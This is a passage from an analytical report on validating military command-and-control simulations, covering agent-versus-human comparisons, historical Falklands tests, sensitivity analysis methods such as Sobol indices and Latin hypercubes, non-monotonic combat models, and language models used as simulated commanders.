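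The 2012 paper says its annexes compare the human and agent runs, but they give only the range of activity in the human runs, which Manso used as a guide when setting up the average agent. The next table shows that range alongside the activity of teams made up entirely of average agents. Each agent run compressed about 70 minutes into seven, so the first four rows scale the agents' activity to an hour of human time.

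| Measure | Human runs, lowest to highest | Agents, Coordinated | Agents, Collaborative and Edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clues shared per hour | 69–455 | 190 | 930 |
| Clues posted per hour | 78–372 | 70 | 230 |
| Website visits per hour | 69–1,443 | 270 | 230 |
| Answers submitted per hour | 40–105 | 200 | 860 |
| Players with the right answer, average per question | 1–7 | 2 | 17 |

In the hierarchy, the agents behave roughly like humans, except that they answer about twice as often as the busiest human team. In the open organisations, they share clues at twice the highest human rate and submit eight times as many answers, and all 17 end up with the right answer to every question. According to Alberts, the designers calibrated the agents with data from many human runs, but agents that resemble individual people do not necessarily behave like a human team when grouped together. The International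 C2 Institute's *18th ICCRTS Proceedings* lists a later paper by Manso and Mary Ruddy on comparing human and agent runs.

In a second mismatch, people behaved differently in Collaborative and Edge teams, but the agents did not. This is because the two types of team have the same contact table, and the agents treat a team leader like any other contact. The agents are therefore a poor guide to delegation that changes an officer's authority but not the communication links.

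In one pair of Edge runs, a team of 17 slow agents counterintuitively scored higher (1.00) than a team of one fast agent and 16 slow ones (0.75). By 395 seconds the fast agent had all four answers right, and no slow agent in either team did. But an Edge team's success depends on its most common answer to each question, so one agent with the right answers isn't enough. In the last 26 seconds the slow agents in both teams improved a great deal, and in the all-slow team this was just enough to make the most common answer right on every question.

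The difference may be due to chance. Manso also ran an all-slow Collaborative team with the same contacts and agents as the all-slow Edge team. At the end, none of its agents had the location right, compared with twelve in an all-slow Edge run. Small differences in timing are the most likely cause. Manso ran each composition only once in the main experiment, so the effect of one fast agent can't be separated from this kind of noise.

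Manso concludes that the runs support NATO's prediction about effectiveness if one groups the approaches into high and low performers. Coordinated C2 is in the high group for effectiveness but the low group for shared awareness. Manso drew the groups after seeing the results, so Coordinated C2 could have fallen in either group without counting against the prediction. Manso did reject the theory's prediction that more connected organisations would use effort most efficiently, because the hierarchy was the most efficient.

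Manso advises checking such findings with people, but NATO's own series of experiments on C2 agility used only agent-based simulations. In one of these, a Canadian model called IMAGE, the agents follow rules that comply as far as possible with NATO's maturity theory, so running the model can show what the theory implies but can hardly refute it.

Agents that forget things might come closer to the human results. Smart and colleagues planned to compare their ACT-R agents with existing data from human ELICIT teams, but left this for future work.

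### The Falklands campaign

In 1982 Britain sent a naval task force to retake the Falkland Islands from Argentina. Moffat describes how the UK defence laboratory used the campaign to test COMAND, a simulation of a whole air and sea campaign. Its simulated commanders range from the joint commander to the leaders of small groups of ships. Each side starts with a plan, a sequence of missions that can branch at set points, such as after the loss of a major warship. Commanders at sea can also react to what the sensors detect. They attack if the odds look good, and otherwise evade the threat and ask for support.

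The laboratory ran the campaign 160 times with different random numbers and compared the losses with the historical record.

| Output | Historical record | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| British ships lost | 9, of which 6 sank and 3 were too damaged to continue | Similar number, but slightly too early from late April to mid-May |
| Weapons that caused those losses | Bombs (7 ships) and air-launched Exocet missiles (2) | Mostly the same, with some ships lost to torpedoes and to Exocets from ships or land |
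| Argentine ships lost | 7, of which the model represents 2 | Close to 2 |
| Argentine aircraft lost | 70, of which 34 were of types and from causes in the model | A little over 34 |

Moffat traces the early British losses to COMAND's inability to apply different rules of engagement in different areas. The real fighting began on April 25 at South Georgia, a separate island, but in the simulation hostilities also began around the Falklands.

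Other differences may not be errors. In about 70% of runs, a British ship was hit by a torpedo from the Argentine submarine *Santa Fe*, which the British actually disabled at the start of the campaign. In some runs the British failed to sink the cruiser *General Belgrano*, and a planned Argentine pincer attack on the British carriers then went ahead and caused heavy losses. Nobody can say whether these runs are unrealistic, because the campaign happened only once. Moffat makes the same point and asks only that the real outcome lie within the spread of simulated ones. A model passes that test more easily if its runs vary widely.

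Total losses depend on the number of engagements and the losses each one causes. The laboratory set the effectiveness of each engagement in advance to its value in the actual war. Moffat argues that this makes the comparison a fair test of the simulated commanders, whose decisions largely determine the number of engagements.

The argument has some force. If the record showed 100 attacks and nine ships lost, a model with the same loss rate would lose nine ships only if its commanders launched about 100 attacks. But comparing the number of attacks would have been more direct. That number also depends on more than command, including the range of the aircraft and the plans the analysts entered. These plans took the British landing force to San Carlos, where Argentina lost most of the 34 aircraft. A version with the same plans and much cruder commanders might have matched the losses equally well,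 but the laboratory would have had to run one to find out.

### The battle of Goose Green

COMAND leaves out the land fighting, so the laboratory tested a smaller model, SIMBAT, on the battle of Goose Green. On May 28 and 29, 1982, a British parachute battlegroup attacked an Argentine force of about the same size. In SIMBAT, each platoon compares what it perceives with situations in its memory to determine whether it prefers to advance, halt or retreat. Orders from above limit how long it may follow that preference.

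The result depends heavily on how well the soldiers fight. The analysts defined strong, medium and weak forces after interviewing veterans of the campaign. 75% of a unit takes part in the fighting in a strong force, compared with 10% in a weak one. Weak forces also tire twice as fast and are certain to suffer shock and surprise. The laboratory ran each of the nine possible pairings 30 times.

Across the pairings, the number of Argentine casualties for each British one ranged from 0.08 to 7.9. A medium British force against a weak Argentine one gave averages of 12 British and 52 Argentine casualties, compared with 18 and 55 killed in the battle. Moffat considers this the expected pairing, since the British were well trained but exhausted, and the Argentines were conscripts with barely four months' training. That is reasonable, but the analysts already knew who had won. If the attack had failed,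 they could have cited tired, shaken paratroopers and fresh defenders to justify a different pairing.

They also compared the timing of five events. The battle began at midnight, and the simulated times are averages for the same pairing.

| Event | Battle | Simulation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burntside House and nearby hill secure | 04:00 | 03:00 | 1 hour early |
| British companies at Coronation Point and through the northern positions | 06:30 | 04:30 | 2 hours early |
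| Advance held up at Darwin Ridge and Middle Hill | 07:30 | 06:15 | 1¼ hours early |
| British take Darwin Ridge and Boca House | 10:30 | 11:15 | ¾ hour late |
| Companies at their final positions | 17:00 | 19:15 | 2¼ hours late |

Moffat's summary figure for this pairing is 1.13, which matches the ratio of the final times, 19¼ hours to 17. The errors at individual stages were larger, but early and late errors partly cancelled. The simulated British reached the northern positions in about 70% of the real time, then took five hours instead of three to break through at Darwin Ridge and Boca House. Surpluses and shortfalls partly cancelled in much the same way when Wynn and colleagues tailored their ELICIT agents.

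Moffat says earlier simulations of this kind of battle always ran much too fast, and attributes the slower pace to the command process together with shock, surprise, fatigue and some soldiers' unwillingness to fight. The runs don't separate these causes. If fatigue alone would have slowed the attack enough, the timing isn't evidence that the simulated commanders are realistic.

An earlier paper from the same laboratory, *Validation of the mission-based approach to representing command and control* (2004), also compares simulations with real conflicts and concludes that the approach is "sufficient for our requirements". The laboratory needed to compare spending on command and control with spending on other equipment. The Falklands campaign and Goose Green cannot test the models for that use, because each was fought only once, under one set of command arrangements. COMAND could reproduce the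 losses of 1982 and still be wrong about how many ships faster decisions would have saved.

### Patterns across many battles

Two tests from one war say little about combat in general. Moffat and Witty (2003), in *Experimental Validation of Metamodels for Intelligent Agents in Conflict*, start from a statistical analysis of many past infantry battles. In open country, the attackers' casualties per defending weapon are proportional to

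(number of attackers / number of defenders)^0.685.

When attackers outnumber defenders three to one, each defending weapon causes 2.1 times as many casualties as it would against equal numbers. In towns, where the exponent on the force ratio is about 0.5, it causes 1.7 times as many.

Another researcher, Michael Lauren, used this result to derive the shape of the line where the two forces meet. A front that starts straight should buckle into a fractal, a line with folds at many scales. Its dimension measures how crumpled it is, from 1 for a straight line to 2 for a line that fills the area. The battle data imply dimensions of 1.685 in open country and 1.5 in towns.

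Moffat and Witty compare these figures with a physics model in which one fluid pushes another out of a porous material. The model gives dimensions from 1.33 to 1.89, and they conclude that it agrees with the historical data. But this range covers more than half of the interval between 1 and 2, so many wrong theories would also agree. The historical dimensions are also inferred from casualty statistics using a theory, not measured from maps of real fronts.

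They also ran ISAAC, the model in which troops move according to weights, more than 100 times. Red agents swarmed towards a defended objective and took it in all but one run. The sizes of Red's clusters followed a power law over the middle of their range, as the theory predicted. These runs test a mathematical theory against a simulation and don't compare the simulation with any battle.

### Officers' judgement

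Moffat's laboratory also uses face validation, which checks whether a model's behaviour, given its inputs, agrees with expert military judgement. This is useful for catching obvious mistakes. An officer would soon notice a platoon that switched between advance and retreat every few minutes. SIMBAT's designers prevented such switching by making it harder for a unit to leave a posture it has adopted, because real commanders are reluctant to keep changing their minds.

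Expert judges are less likely to catch an error that they share with the modellers. If the modellers take their rules from doctrine that the judges learned at staff college, the simulated commander will look right to the judges even where officers in battle act differently. The problem is worse for a simulated enemy, because the judges know its doctrine only second-hand.

A blind test would be more demanding. An analyst could show an officer 20 pairs of decision logs, each with one log from a real headquarters and one from the model, and ask which is which. Someone who is guessing gets 15 or more right about 2% of the time, so a score that high would be good evidence that the officer can tell them apart. A lower score would not show that the logs are equivalent, because an officer who can spot the simulation in 60% of pairs has only a 13% chance of getting 15 or more right.

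### What the tests could have refuted

Moffat follows the philosopher Karl Popper and considers a model valid if nobody has yet refuted it within its stated assumptions. By that standard, a test is more useful if it would have eliminated more wrong models. For each test, the table gives an example of a wrong model it would probably eliminate and one it would probably miss.

| Test | Would probably catch | Would probably miss |
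|---|---|---|
| ELICIT with people and agents | Agents that make a hierarchy far more reliable than people do | Agents that can't cope with false reports, since every clue is true |
| COMAND and the Falklands | Commanders who attack far too often or too rarely | Commanders who attack as often as in 1982 for the wrong reasons |
| SIMBAT and Goose Green | A model that gets the result wrong in all nine pairings | A model that needs the wrong pairing to get the result right |
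| Officers' judgement | Commanders who plainly violate doctrine | Commanders who follow doctrine where real officers depart from it |

The ELICIT comparison used an artificial puzzle and few human runs, but it is the most informative of these tests for decisions about delegation, because it is the only one in which researchers changed the organisation and observed people in each version. The agents also clearly failed in it, which is a reason not to use them to predict how well a human hierarchy will perform. The Falklands tests involved real combat, but the same laboratory built both models and tested them on the same war, knowing the outcome beforehand.

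Analysts can avoid part of this problem by holding back some data for testing. Moffat fitted a statistical model of decisions to four games in a series of eight, then tested it on the other four. Recording a prediction before the event is better still. In the two-stage approval example, an analyst could write down what each version of the division's model predicts for an exercise in which software decides instantly. Out of 40 requests, the slow-relay model predicts about 22 timely decisions and the slow-decision model about 33. One morning's exercise would usually be enough to reject at least one of them.

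## What sensitivity analysis can and cannot show

Sensitivity analysis measures how much a model's output changes when its inputs change. A division planning an exercise can time only some of what its headquarters does, and sensitivity analysis helps it choose which measurements matter most. The analysis can also show a commander that a conclusion depends on one doubtful number. But it uses no data from outside the model, so it cannot show whether the model matches a real headquarters.

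*Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes sensitivity analysis from uncertainty analysis, which estimates how uncertain a prediction is. Sensitivity analysis divides that uncertainty among the inputs. For example, it might show that one input accounts for 70% of the variation in the output.

### Changing one input at a time

The most obvious method is to set one input at a time to its lowest and highest plausible values, keep the others at their best estimates, and record the output. The results are easy to interpret because any change in the output must come from the input that changed.

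Varying one input at a time can fail completely when the effect of one input depends on another. Let X₁ describe where the better information is, from −1 (all at division) to 1 (all at brigade), and let X₂ describe where the authority to approve strikes is, on the same scale. Suppose performance is Y = X₁·X₂, so that the organisation does well when information and authority are in the same place and badly when they are in different places. An analyst who starts with both inputs at 0 and moves either one alone gets Y = 0 every time. The analyst could easily conclude that neither input matters, even though Y ranges from −1 to 1 when both vary.

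The problem gets worse with more inputs. The possible combinations of three inputs can be drawn as a cube. Moving one input at a time from the centre reaches the middle of each face but never a corner, and all the points lie within a sphere that fills about half the cube. Saltelli and colleagues calculate that with ten inputs the equivalent sphere fills only 0.25% of the space, so the method leaves the rest unexplored. They consider the method adequate only for a model proven to be linear.

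They nevertheless found it in many highly cited papers and suggest several reasons. Modellers trust their best estimates and don't like to move far from them. Models crash more often when many inputs change together. An analysis that varies every input may also give a range of outcomes too wide to please the client, such as one that includes both large gains and large losses.

### Sobol indices

A global method varies all the inputs together. The best-known measures are the Sobol indices, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol, which divide up the variance of the output. For independent inputs, the first-order index of input Xᵢ is

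Sᵢ = Var(E[Y | Xᵢ]) / Var(Y).

To calculate it, the analyst fixes Xᵢ at some value, averages the output over all the other inputs, and measures how much this average varies as Xᵢ changes. The result is the share of the variance that would disappear, on average, if someone found out the true value of Xᵢ. The total index also includes the effects that Xᵢ has in combination with other inputs:

S_Tᵢ = E[Var(Y | X₋ᵢ)] / Var(Y),

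where X₋ᵢ stands for all the inputs except Xᵢ. Here the analyst fixes everything else, measures how much the output still varies because of Xᵢ, and averages that over the possible values of the others.

In the example of information and authority, let both inputs be uniform between −1 and 1. Each has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1/3, so Y has a variance of 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9. If we fix X₁ at any value, the average of Y is X₁ × 0 = 0. This average is the same for every value of X₁, so S₁ = 0. If we fix X₂ instead, the variance of Y is X₂²/3, which averages 1/9 over the values of X₂, so S_T₁ = (1/9)/(1/9) = 1. By symmetry, X₂ has the same indices. All of the variance in Y therefore comes from the interaction between the two inputs.

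A high first-order index identifies an input worth measuring. *Variance-based global sensitivity analysis of numerical models using R* (2022) explains that an input has no influence only if its total index is close to zero, so an analyst should check that index before deciding to stop varying the input. The difference between an input's total and first-order indices is the share of output variance that comes from its interactions with other inputs.

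For most models, the analyst has to estimate the indices from runs. The usual scheme draws two independent sets of N input combinations. For each of the k inputs, it then makes another set by copying the first and replacing that input's values with those from the second. This gives k + 2 sets, or N(k + 2) runs. Rohr and Nardini (2025), in *A novel sensitivity analysis method for agent-based models*, needed 512 × 12 = 6,144 combinations for ten inputs to a model of tumour growth. With 50 inputs, roughly the number of settings in one abELICIT agent, and N = 1,000, the scheme takes 52,000 runs. Manso's agent runs lasted about seven minutes each, so one computer would need around 250 days. Even N = 1,000 may be too small, since *A review on global sensitivity analysis methods* (2014) reports that estimating a single input's index to within 10% can take as many as 10,000 runs.

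Those figures don't include repeated runs to average out chance. Suppose each run of the two-stage approval example simulates one strike request, which the officer either decides in time or does not. If the mean relay time varies evenly between 2 and 14 minutes and the mean deliberation time between 1 and 3, the inputs account for only 4% of the variance in the outcomes, and chance accounts for the rest. If the analyst averages 30 requests for each combination of inputs, the inputs' share rises to 56%, and with 1,000 requests it reaches 98%. Thirty repeats of the 52,000 abELICIT runs would take one computer more than twenty years.

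Analysts can reduce the number of runs by grouping inputs. If they sort the agent's 50 settings into five groups, such as delays and habits of sharing, and vary each group as a unit, the same scheme takes 7,000 runs. They learn which group matters, but not which setting within it. The Morris method screens many inputs with fewer runs. It still changes one input at a time, but from many random starting points. Rohr and Nardini warn that it ignores interactions, whereas Saltelli and colleagues count it as a global method. In the example of information and authority, it would at least show that both inputs matter, because few starting points would be near the centre, but analysts could not use it to distinguish an interaction from a curved response to a single input.

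### Data farming and experimental designs

Data farming means running a model thousands of times over a designed set of inputs and analysing the results statistically. Aros and McDonald (2023), in *Squashing Bugs and Improving Design*, contrast it with data mining, in which analysts search data they already have. Data farmers choose the inputs themselves, so they can separate causes that occur together in existing records. They decide which inputs to vary, over what ranges and at how many values. They then run the model on a large computer and use the results to plan the next experiment.

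The simplest design runs the model with every combination of input values. Seven inputs with three values each have 3⁷ = 2,187 combinations, which is manageable, but fifty inputs with only two values each have about 10¹⁵, too many to run. Trying only two values per input also hides curvature, such as a delay that does no harm until it passes ten minutes.

A Latin hypercube needs far fewer runs. The analyst divides each input's range into as many levels as there are runs, and uses each level exactly once. Here is a design with five runs for the approval example:

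| Run | Mean relay time, minutes | Mean deliberation time, minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 |
| 4 | 11 | 1 |
| 5 | 14 | 2.5 |

The full grid would take 25 runs. The deliberation times in the last column are ordered so that the correlation between the two columns is exactly zero. If they ran from shortest to longest, both delays would rise together and nobody could tell which one made decisions late. With dozens of inputs, it is hard to get exactly zero correlation for every pair in a small design, so analysts use nearly orthogonal Latin hypercubes, which keep all the correlations close to zero. Aros and McDonald also use a related design for categorical inputs, such as a choice between rules of engagement.

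The analyst then usually fits a metamodel, a simple statistical approximation of the simulation such as a regression or a decision tree, to see which inputs drive the results. But a search through 50 inputs and 20 outputs tests 1,000 relationships, and at the usual 5% level about 50 of them will look significant by chance. With tens of thousands of runs, a real effect can also be statistically significant but too small to matter.

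### Command tasks in an infantry company

A South Korean study used the full grid to find out which of a company's command tasks most need to be fast. In its agent-based model, 90 soldiers attack a hill held by 48. One platoon supports the attack with fire, another opens a passage through the obstacles, and the third assaults. A simulated company commander picks the weakest point in the obstacles, gives each platoon its task and calls for mortar fire. Three simulated platoon leaders choose routes and report back. The measure of merit is the number of defenders killed per attacker killed.

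The researchers varied five command delays and two measures of training, and ran each of the 2,187 combinations 20 times, for 43,740 runs. The shares below are the sums of squares from their analysis of variance, each divided by the total. Because the design is balanced, each share estimates a first-order Sobol index over the values tried.

| Input | Values tried | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|
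| Company commander's time to request mortar fire | 3, 5, 10 minutes | 31% |
| Company commander's time to decide | 3, 5, 10 minutes | 28% |
| Attackers' chance of hitting a target | 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 | 19% |
| Time to breach the obstacles | 2, 4, 6 minutes | 0.8% |
| Platoon leaders' time to decide | 3, 5, 10 minutes | 0.6% |
| Company commander's time to give orders | 1, 3, 5 minutes | under 0.01% |
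| Platoon leaders' time to give orders and report | 1, 3, 5 minutes | under 0.01% |

Most of the remaining 21% of the variance comes from chance and from interactions that the analysis left out. The analysis did include the interaction between the platoon leaders' decision time and their soldiers' marksmanship, which was highly statistically significant but explained only 0.1% of the variance.

The researchers also tested whether fast command could make up for weaker training. Moderately trained soldiers under a company commander who decided in three minutes killed 1.02 defenders for each attacker lost, while well-trained soldiers under one who took ten minutes killed 0.83. The result was reversed for platoon leaders. Moderately trained soldiers with fast leaders killed 0.89 defenders for each attacker lost, while well-trained soldiers with slow leaders killed 1.03. The researchers recommend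 more command training for company commanders and conclude that small units need not put much effort into giving orders and reporting faster.

That last conclusion needs checking. If the commander must decide on an order and then transmit it, an extra minute spent on either should delay the platoons equally. Yet in the model, only slower decisions worsened the outcome. The model may apply the two delays at different points in the battle, or the program may contain an error, but the study does not explain the difference. Saltelli and colleagues recommend sensitivity analysis partly because such surprises can expose mistakes in a model.

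### Program errors in WRENCH

Aros and McDonald, of the US Naval Postgraduate School, made that kind of checking their main purpose. Their model, WRENCH, represents security forces guarding a compound against a crowd that may turn hostile. Each civilian has emotions, a degree of hostility and a belief about whether the forces are legitimate, and civilians can form groups. The forces have lethal and less-lethal weapons and follow rules of engagement that the user sets. There is too little real-world data to validate the model by traditional methods.

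One experiment varied ten inputs, five of them categorical. The categorical inputs alone have 1,440 possible combinations, but a nearly orthogonal design covered all ten inputs with 100 combinations, each repeated 30 times. This was one of more than a dozen experiments conducted over three years, with hundreds of thousands of runs in all.

The simplest benefit was that the large number of runs revealed rare programming errors. After several rounds of experiments, the team believed it had fixed every error that could stop the program. A larger experiment of 55,330 runs then revealed two more, one of which occurred in five runs and the other in three. At those rates, an experiment of 3,000 runs would have had about a 24% chance of revealing the more common error and a 15% chance of revealing the rarer one.

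Other errors let the program finish but produced wrong results. Frightened civilians formed surprisingly few small groups compared with larger ones, because the program multiplied the distance at which people could find others to join by the level of their existing group. Individuals were at level 0, so they could join only someone standing in practically the same spot. Another error showed up only when the team plotted single civilians over time instead of looking at averages. Some people's belief in the forces' legitimacy changed implausibly fast, because the program never cleared its list of the weapon effects they had experienced or seen and counted the old ones again at each update.

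Patrol vehicles sometimes stood still for so long that it looked like an error, but the cause was people blocking the road. The longest delays, averaging over 16 minutes, came in runs that ended with at least 70 protesters, had no intruder in the first 32 seconds and had a security force with a cautious or nurturing attitude to the crowd. Aros and McDonald consider such delays realistic for a force that does not clear roads. They concluded that the model needs a road-clearing rule to represent forces that do, because the delays significantly affected the results.

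They also report that severe weapons made the civilians more hostile and less inclined to see the forces as legitimate, and that this expected result increased their confidence in the model's validity. The result is weaker evidence than the errors they found, because the rules already link weapon effects to hostility and legitimacy. It mostly confirms that the program follows its rules.

### How assumed ranges decide the ranking

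Every ranking of inputs depends on how far the analyst lets each one vary. In the approval example, the share of requests decided in time is 10/(10 + r) × 10/(10 + d), where r is the mean relay time and d is the mean deliberation time. Suppose two analysts start from a relay time of 8 minutes and a deliberation time of 2 minutes, and vary one input at a time. The first has good records of deliberation times but only a rough idea of relay times, while the second has good records of relay times but only a rough idea of deliberation times. The swing is the difference between the highest and lowest shares as one input varies.

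| | Range of relay | Swing | Range of deliberation | Swing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First analyst | 2 to 14 minutes | 0.347 | 1 to 3 minutes | 0.078 |
| Second analyst | 7 to 9 minutes | 0.052 | 0 to 14 minutes | 0.324 |

Although both analysts use the same model and the same best estimates, the first would report that the relay matters more than four times as much as the deliberation, and the second that the deliberation matters six times as much as the relay.

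The two analysts still disagree if they use Sobol indices. With each input uniform over that analyst's range, the first gets first-order indices of 0.94 for the relay and 0.05 for the deliberation, and the second gets 0.02 and 0.98. If both inputs vary from 2 to 14 minutes, each first-order index is 0.49, because the formula is symmetric in the two delays.

Neither analyst has made a mistake if the ranges reflect what each of them doesn't know. The first should time the relay and the second should time the deliberation. But it would be wrong to tell a commander that "the relay is what matters in this headquarters", because the ranking reflects the state of the records, not the headquarters itself.

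A range can also describe what the division is able to change. If a new radio could shorten the relay only from 8 minutes to 7, while software could eliminate the deliberation, comparing those two changes would help the division decide which to buy. If an analyst varies one input across the limits of present knowledge and another across the limits of possible reform, the resulting ranking serves neither purpose. Varying every input by the same percentage, here 10% either way, gives swings of 0.041 for the relay and 0.015 for the deliberation. This method assumes that the division knows both delays equally well in proportion to their size, so it is less neutral than it looks.

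Saltelli and colleagues want reviewers of policy models to check whether anyone has inflated or deflated the input ranges. In a study of software for headquarters, a supplier could make the deciding officer look like the bottleneck by assuming a wide enough range for the officer's delay.

### When more troops lead to defeat

So far, a longer delay has always meant fewer timely decisions, but some combat models are less regular. The RAND report *Non-Monotonicity, Chaos and Combat Models* (Dewar, Gillogly and Juncosa, 1991) describes a simple non-monotonic model, in which giving one side more capability could make that side lose. This happened because the simulated commanders called for reinforcements according to the state of the battle.

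In the model, Blue and Red wear each other down according to Lanchester's equations. At every time step, each side checks the force ratio and its own losses, and may call for a block of 300 reserves, which arrives 70 steps later, or withdraw. Blue calls for reserves if Red outnumbers it by at least four to one. If Blue starts with 450 soldiers and Red with 1,790, the ratio is just under four, and Blue makes its first call after about four steps. If Red starts with 1,800, Blue calls at once. Ten extra Red soldiers therefore bring 300 Blue reserves into the battle about four steps earlier. The earlier arrival changes when each side next reaches one of its thresholds, and the difference can grow until it changes the winner.

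Vinyard (2001), in *Reducing Non-Monotonicities in Combat Models*, mapped the results of a combat model. When Blue starts with 900 soldiers, Red wins if it has more than about 2,800, as one would expect. When Blue starts with 450, the winner changes repeatedly as Red grows from 700 to 1,800. Because the model is deterministic, repeating a run gives the same answer and does not expose the problem. Vinyard then used Latin hypercubes to search the model's 18 parameters, two at a time, while setting the other 16 to various values. Of the 144 resulting maps, 78 contained non-monotonic regions. Dewar and colleagues showed that larger and more complex models can also be non-monotonic.

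Analysts argued for years about how to remedy this irregularity. Some proposed adding randomness, so that each point on the map shows a probability of winning instead of a definite win or loss. *A Study of Non-Monotonicity and Randomness in Combat Models* (Lucas, 1997) showed that the results depend on where the modeller adds randomness and how much. In Vinyard's experiments, random attrition rates reduced the irregularity about ten-thousandfold on average, but some other ways of adding randomness made it a hundred times worse.

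Others blamed the chaos on the simulated commanders. Vinyard recounts that, in the part of the model examined, an analyst named Cooper eliminated the irregularities by making each side count its reserves, as well as the troops already fighting, when deciding whether to withdraw. On this view, much of the chaos came from commanders withdrawing while reinforcements were on their way. But small differences may also decide real battles, so a model without any such effects could be less realistic. Dewar and colleagues left open whether the chaos in their model reflects anything on a battlefield.

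Analysts often defend an unvalidated model by claiming only that it can show which of two options is better. They hope that errors in the inputs will affect both options equally and cancel out. *Non-Monotonicity, Chaos and Combat Models* (1997), the journal version of the RAND report, points out that such comparisons require a monotonic model. The original report gave two ways to make them safely, either removing the modelled decisions or verifying that the model is monotonic in the region of interest. Analysts studying command cannot remove the decisions, so they have to verify monotonicity.

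This matters most when two C2 approaches have similar scores. Suppose a model gives 0.46 as the share of requests decided in time under one approach and 0.48 under another. About 10,000 simulated requests under each would usually be enough to rule out chance, but not to show whether the lead survives a small change in the inputs. In the approval example, a 45-second error in the relay time shifts the share by the full 0.02. A better test is to run both approaches over several hundred designed combinations of inputs, with repeats, and count how often each approach leads. If the same approach leads nearly everywhere, the ranking is robust within the model. If the lead keeps changing between neighbouring combinations, the analyst should report that the model cannot rank them.

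Manso's runs with software agents provide a useful benchmark because the Collaborative and Edge teams differed only in how they were scored. They averaged 61.85 and 61.96 correct answers respectively, with standard deviations above 7. The difference of 0.11 can come only from chance and timing.

### What lies outside the inputs

Sensitivity analysis can rank only the inputs a model has. In the infantry-company model, a commander who takes ten minutes to decide chooses the weakest point by the same rule as one who takes three. Because extra time never improves the decision, the analysis could show that slow decisions do harm or make no difference, but not that they help. The study therefore can't show how long a company commander should spend on a decision.

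A small addition to the approval example shows how much such an omission can matter. Suppose an officer who takes d minutes on average makes the right decision with probability (d + 1)/(d + 2), which is 0.5 for a snap judgement and 0.75 for an average of two minutes. With a relay of 8 minutes, the share of requests that get a decision both right and in time is

10/18 × 10/(10 + d) × (d + 1)/(d + 2).

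This share is 0.278 if the officer decides instantly and 0.347 if he takes an average of two minutes, which is the best average time. In the original model, shortening the deliberation always improves the result. Varying the two delays in that model would not show that hurrying the officer could do harm, because the model does not include mistakes.

Analysts can add a mechanism they suspect and vary it like any other input. They might give the officer an error rate that depends on time, let the program's errors occur together, or reword the instructions if a language model plays the commander. This is often the most valuable kind of sensitivity analysis, but it can only test mechanisms that someone has thought of.

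A result that holds across all the inputs tested may still be false in the real world. Manso's Coordinated hierarchy did well with every mix of slow, average and fast agents, but poorly with people. In one of the human runs the coordinator never submitted an answer, and none of the mixes included a coordinator like that.

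## Language models used as simulated commanders

A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text how to continue a passage. It will make and explain a decision when given a description of a crisis and asked for one, even if no modeller wrote a rule for that crisis. Most studies of language models as simulated commanders have them play national leaders or their advisers in a crisis, so the results apply only indirectly to an officer handling strike requests.

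### Stand-in, opponent or candidate

A language model can play three roles in a simulated headquarters. It can be a stand-in for a human commander, an opponent representing the enemy, or a candidate that an armed force proposes to use in real operations and is testing in the simulation. The same program could play all three roles, but each role needs different evidence to validate it.

A model used as a stand-in for officers should decide as they do, mistakes included. If officers misjudge one strike request in twenty and the model misjudges none, the model is a poor stand-in, although it may be an excellent candidate. To validate a stand-in, an analyst would give officers and the model the same requests and compare how often each approves them. The analyst should also check that both change their decisions in the same way when the evidence gets worse or the queue gets longer.

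The requirements for a simulated opponent depend on its purpose. An opponent meant to predict a particular enemy has to match that enemy's commanders, about whom there is even less evidence than about one's own. If the purpose is to find weaknesses in a plan, the opponent only has to be resourceful within the rules, because an attack that defeats the plan is worth knowing about regardless of who thought of it. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, add that adversaries may themselves take advice from language models. Knowing which models they use could then help predict their decisions.

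If a model is a candidate for military use, its resemblance to people may be irrelevant. The analyst needs to know whether its decisions are lawful, correct and timely, and has to test the version, instructions and data that the force will use. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulated conflicts with GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1 and scored their choice of targets against measures based on the law of war, without human players for comparison. All three models attacked civilian objects. LLaMA averaged 3.47 such strikes per simulation and Gemini 0.90. Drinkall does not claim that these figures predict how systems adapted for military use would behave, and the developers have since released newer models. The study is mainly useful for its method, which an armed force could apply to its own candidate.

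### What replaces the written rule

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes one of the early designs. Eight copies of one language model each lead a fictional nation for 14 simulated days. Each copy's prompt assigns it the role of making military and foreign-policy decisions, and describes the nations' goals and history. Each copy's memory is a record of earlier actions and their consequences, which the program adds to the prompt each day. The copy writes a short private assessment, then chooses up to three actions from a list of 27 that runs from trade agreements to a nuclear strike. It can also send messages. A separate language model, acting as adjudicator, describes the consequences, while fixed formulas update quantities such as military capacity.

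The modeller no longer writes decision rules but still has to choose many settings, which do the work of parameters.

| Part of the commander | With written rules | With a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences | Weights and thresholds | The model, its version and the wording of the role prompt |
| Memory | Tables and rates of forgetting | How much of the history the prompt contains |
| Possible actions | The moves in the program | A menu, or free text that an adjudicator interprets |
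| Chance | Random draws from stated distributions | Temperature, which sets how random the output is |
| Consequences | Combat rules | Often a second language model |

Sensitivity to a prompt's wording is harder to analyse than sensitivity to a numerical weight. An analyst can vary a weight from 1 to 3 and spread the runs evenly over that range, but sentences have no such scale. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) notes that there is no well-defined population of prompts to sample from, and that even a trivial change of wording may alter what an experiment tests. A sensitivity analysis can therefore cover only the paraphrases the analyst thought of.

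A developer may also update the model halfway through a study, so League and Dawson recommend fixing the version or storing the model locally. But the most advanced models, which may be the ones commanders use, may be available only through the developers' own services.

A language model's output does not include the time a person would take to decide. Suppose a language model stands in for the deciding officer in the two-stage approval example and answers almost at once. If the analyst forgets to add the officer's average decision time of two minutes, the simulated share of decisions that come in time will be 0.556 instead of 0.463, the correct figure for the human headquarters. If the model is instead a candidate for the officer's role, the simulation should use the model's own response time.

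### Comparisons with human players

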